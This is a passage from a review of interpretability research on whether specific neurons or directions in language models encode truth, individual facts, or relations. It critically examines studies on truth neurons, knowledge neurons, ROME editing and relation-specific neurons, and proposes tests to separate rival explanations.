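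These results support a truth direction in the middle layers for simple factual statements, but they don't show that one direction represents truth in general. They come from probes on whole layers, not single neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had searched for a small set of truth neurons without success.

### How researchers selected truth neurons

*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports sets of 35 to 655 truth neurons in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to lead models to give false answers, many of them popular misconceptions. Each prompt contains a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and the model replies with a letter.

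For each unit, the researchers estimated its contribution to the probability of the correct letter and to that of the incorrect letter, using the same step-by-step method that Gamboa and colleagues later used for bias. They then took the difference:

$$D = \text{Attr}(\text{correct letter}) - \text{Attr}(\text{incorrect letter})$$

A unit that raises the probability of the correct letter by 0.03 and lowers that of the other letter by 0.02 would have a $D$ of 0.05. The search covered attention blocks as well as MLP blocks, so some of the "truth neurons" may not be neurons in the usual sense.

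The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they selected the units whose $D$ exceeded a set percentage of the highest value, then kept those selected on at least 40% of the questions. They used half the data for this selection and the other half to test whether the average $D$ was above zero, with a Bonferroni correction.

Finally, they set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and two other sets of questions. TriviaQA had two possible answers per question in this test, and MMLU has four:

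| Model | Units set to zero | TruthfulQA | Change on TriviaQA | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | −9.2 | −3.0 |

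Setting the same number of random units to zero changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than 0.7 points in every model.

### Which readings the truth-neuron experiment excludes

The design deals with several rival explanations. The answers were in random order, so a unit that favours A would not pass. The two answers usually have a similar length and format, which makes wording a less likely cue. The effect was fairly even across TruthfulQA's categories, so the units probably aren't specific to one topic. Because many of the false answers are popular, the questions partly separate truth from common opinion.

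The design doesn't separate truth from the model's own choice, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. A unit that strengthens whatever answer the model prefers, or that matches this answer with its letter, would have a positive $D$ on nearly all of them. The researchers dropped the other questions because the model may lack the knowledge to answer them. That is reasonable, but those questions could have helped separate truth from the model's choice.

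The accuracies also fit these rival readings. On two-option questions, a model that always answered A would be right about half the time, and four of the six models ended within one percentage point of 50%. OLMo 2 7B was close to 50% even before the intervention, so its TruthfulQA result provides little evidence about truth. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed. Damage to a general ability to tell true from false should have affected both, so a problem with four-option questions seems more likely.

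Llama 3.1 8B is the most interesting case, because it fell clearly below 50%. If nearly all its replies were valid letters, it had begun to choose false answers more often than true ones. Its 37 units may help it avoid popular misconceptions, which would be a useful finding but narrower than one about "truth".

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues chose the selection threshold separately for each model. They started at 20% and adjusted it until performance changed noticeably and the model could still follow instructions, ending with values from 1% to 25%. Some drop on TruthfulQA was therefore part of the procedure. TriviaQA and MMLU are better tests, but the researchers report no results for random units on them. They also leave the neurons' specific characteristics to future work, so there is no evidence yet about what makes them fire.

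### Relations between entities and relational words

"Relation" can mean a link between two entities, such as Ireland and its capital, Dublin, or the words that connect parts of a sentence, such as *of* and *into*. The word *of* appears in both "the capital of Ireland" and "a slice of bread", so a neuron that fires on it doesn't detect any particular link. Neuron N2460, which *Darkness Visible* labels "relational embedding", may be relational only in the second sense. The best-known studies are about links between entities, and a catalogue should list the neurons from those studies separately.

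### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express single facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and wrote each fact as two entities and a relation, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. For each fact they used several differently worded prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", with 253,448 prompts in total for 27,738 facts and 34 relations.

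For each prompt, the researchers scored every MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right word and kept those with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only neurons shared by most of the prompts for the same fact, to remove those that respond to a particular wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers had adjusted the required share of prompts until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number isn't a discovery about BERT.

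Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations, which suggests that some of the neurons are tied to the relation rather than the individual fact.

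The researchers also tried to erase four relations by removing the output of 20 neurons for each. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse. Removing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity for that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, but for other relations by only 1.1%. The effect was selective, but BERT was already very poor at predicting birthplaces. Removing the citizenship neurons raised perplexity for citizenship from 28 to 38, still far below the average of about 150 for the other relations, so "erased" is too strong a word.

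Dai and colleagues also found that the neurons were more active on web texts that mention both entities than on texts that mention only the first. The average activation was 0.485 in the first group and 0.019 in the second. However, the missing word was the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that helps to predict names of cities could show the same difference. In their example for Dublin, the two texts with the highest activations both contain the phrase "the capital and largest city", so the neurons might respond to this wording rather than to the fact.

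The researchers describe the editing experiments as a proof of concept. They add that they tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts with one-word answers, and that people can express knowledge less directly.

### Stored facts or patterns of expression

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words *this* and *that* and another for the plural words *these* and *those*. Setting the plural neuron to zero made other plural words, such as *both* and *several*, less likely. It also affected *scattered*, which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not only the grammatical rule.

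The changes were rarely large enough to alter BERT's choice. For the kinds of sentence the paper reports in detail, BERT switched from the right form to the wrong one in at most 5.2% of cases. Editing knowledge neurons also often failed to change a factual answer to the intended new one. In other researchers' tests on two larger models, it succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing MLP weights. ROME succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts it was meant to change, but the changes often didn't extend to equivalent statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they changed its answer for who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still gave a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP neurons store "token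 expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which don't amount to knowledge.

The grammar result is a good objection to the name because it shows that the search finds neurons that affect a chosen word, whether the word depends on a fact or on grammar. It doesn't show that the neurons for Dublin are unrelated to the fact. The test of reversed statements is demanding, since a model could store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". But the failure on "tooth pain" is hard to reconcile with a change in the model's stored information about dentists. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which also counts against the fact being stored in about four.

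### Neurons for a whole relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to a relation, regardless of the entities involved. They studied 12 relations in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

For each relation, they took the prompts that the model answered correctly and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each unit's output over all the tokens in a prompt, scored each unit by average precision, and kept the top 3,000 of 835,584 units in the smaller model. Their list differs from a normal catalogue of neurons because, in a gated model, they count the gate product and the input product separately, along with each entry of the MLP block's output, so one neuron can appear twice.

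They then set the 3,000 units to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. Since the new facts involved different people, companies and places, the units can't just represent the entities used to find them. This is stronger evidence that units represent a relation than the study of single facts provides.

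However, accuracy reached zero for only one relation in one model. The number of units that mattered also varied widely between relations. In the smaller model, removing 50 units lowered accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, while removing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%.

The units also seem to work together. The researchers collected 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly with the top 1,000 units removed but incorrectly with the top 3,000 removed. When they removed only the lower-ranked 2,000 of those 3,000 units, the model failed on 25 of the questions.

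### Overlap between relations

Two random sets of 3,000 units would share about 11. In the smaller model, the sets for "father" and "mother" shared 2,053, and those for "occupation" and "sport position" shared 297. A catalogue that allows one relation per unit would have to put each unit shared by "father" and "mother" under one or the other, though "parent" might fit better. That label would also need testing, because the questions about fathers and mothers involved many of the same celebrities.

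Sets that share units don't always share a function. The sets for a company's chief executive and its headquarters overlapped considerably, but removing the chief executive set slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. Removing the units for a person's sport harmed answers about the person's position in that sport, but removing the units for position did not harm answers about the sport. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern of such effects across the two models, so a catalogue of one model's units may be a poor guide to the other's.

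Some of the overlap comes from the kinds of things a relation connects. The researchers searched for units for concepts such as "company" and found that these overlapped with the units for company executives. Most units appeared in only one of the two lists, though, which suggests that the relation units do more than detect topics.

A bigger problem is that the units may be responding to the wording of the prompts. All the prompts about chief executives contain "CEO", and the other prompts presumably don't, so a unit that fires on this word would get a nearly perfect score. The new facts used the same wording, so they don't rule this out. The best evidence against this explanation is that removing the units also lowered accuracy in most of the five other languages tested. But in the larger model, removing the units for a landmark's country destroyed the answers in English and not in German.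 The researchers point out that 12 relations are a narrow selection and that the languages they tested don't represent the full range.

### Tests that would justify the names

In both categories, the researchers chose names that are broader than their results. The evidence for the four claims is as follows:

| Units | Fire on it | Fire on little else | Model uses them | Account for the behaviour |
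|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth directions | yes, for simple facts in the middle layers | doubtful; they vary with task and prompt | some evidence from interventions | not shown |
| truth neurons | not tested | not tested | yes, for choosing some answers | not shown |
| knowledge neurons | yes, on texts that state the fact | doubtful; the texts share wording | yes, for the missing word | no; edits often leave the answer unchanged |
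| relation-specific neurons | yes, on prompts about the relation | tested only against other relations | yes, for most of the 12 | partly; some answers survive |

For truth neurons, a useful test would be to ask the model for the false answer instead of the true one. A third task could ask which option contains a given word, which requires a letter but no judgement about truth. The rival readings predict different results when researchers set the neurons to zero:

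| What the neurons do | Choosing the true answer | Choosing the false answer | Finding a given word |
|---|---|---|---|
| push the model towards true answers | worse | better | unchanged |
| carry information about which answer is true | worse | worse | unchanged |
| match the chosen answer with its letter | worse | worse | worse |

The first two results, but not the third, would support a label that mentions truth, provided they held for negated statements, new topics and answers without letters.

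To test relation neurons, researchers could vary the wording and the relation separately. "The person in charge of NVIDIA is" involves the same relation without the word "CEO", while "The letters CEO stand for" contains the word but isn't about any company. Neurons for the relation should affect the model's answer to the first prompt but not the second. If the opposite happens, the label should be "the word *CEO*".
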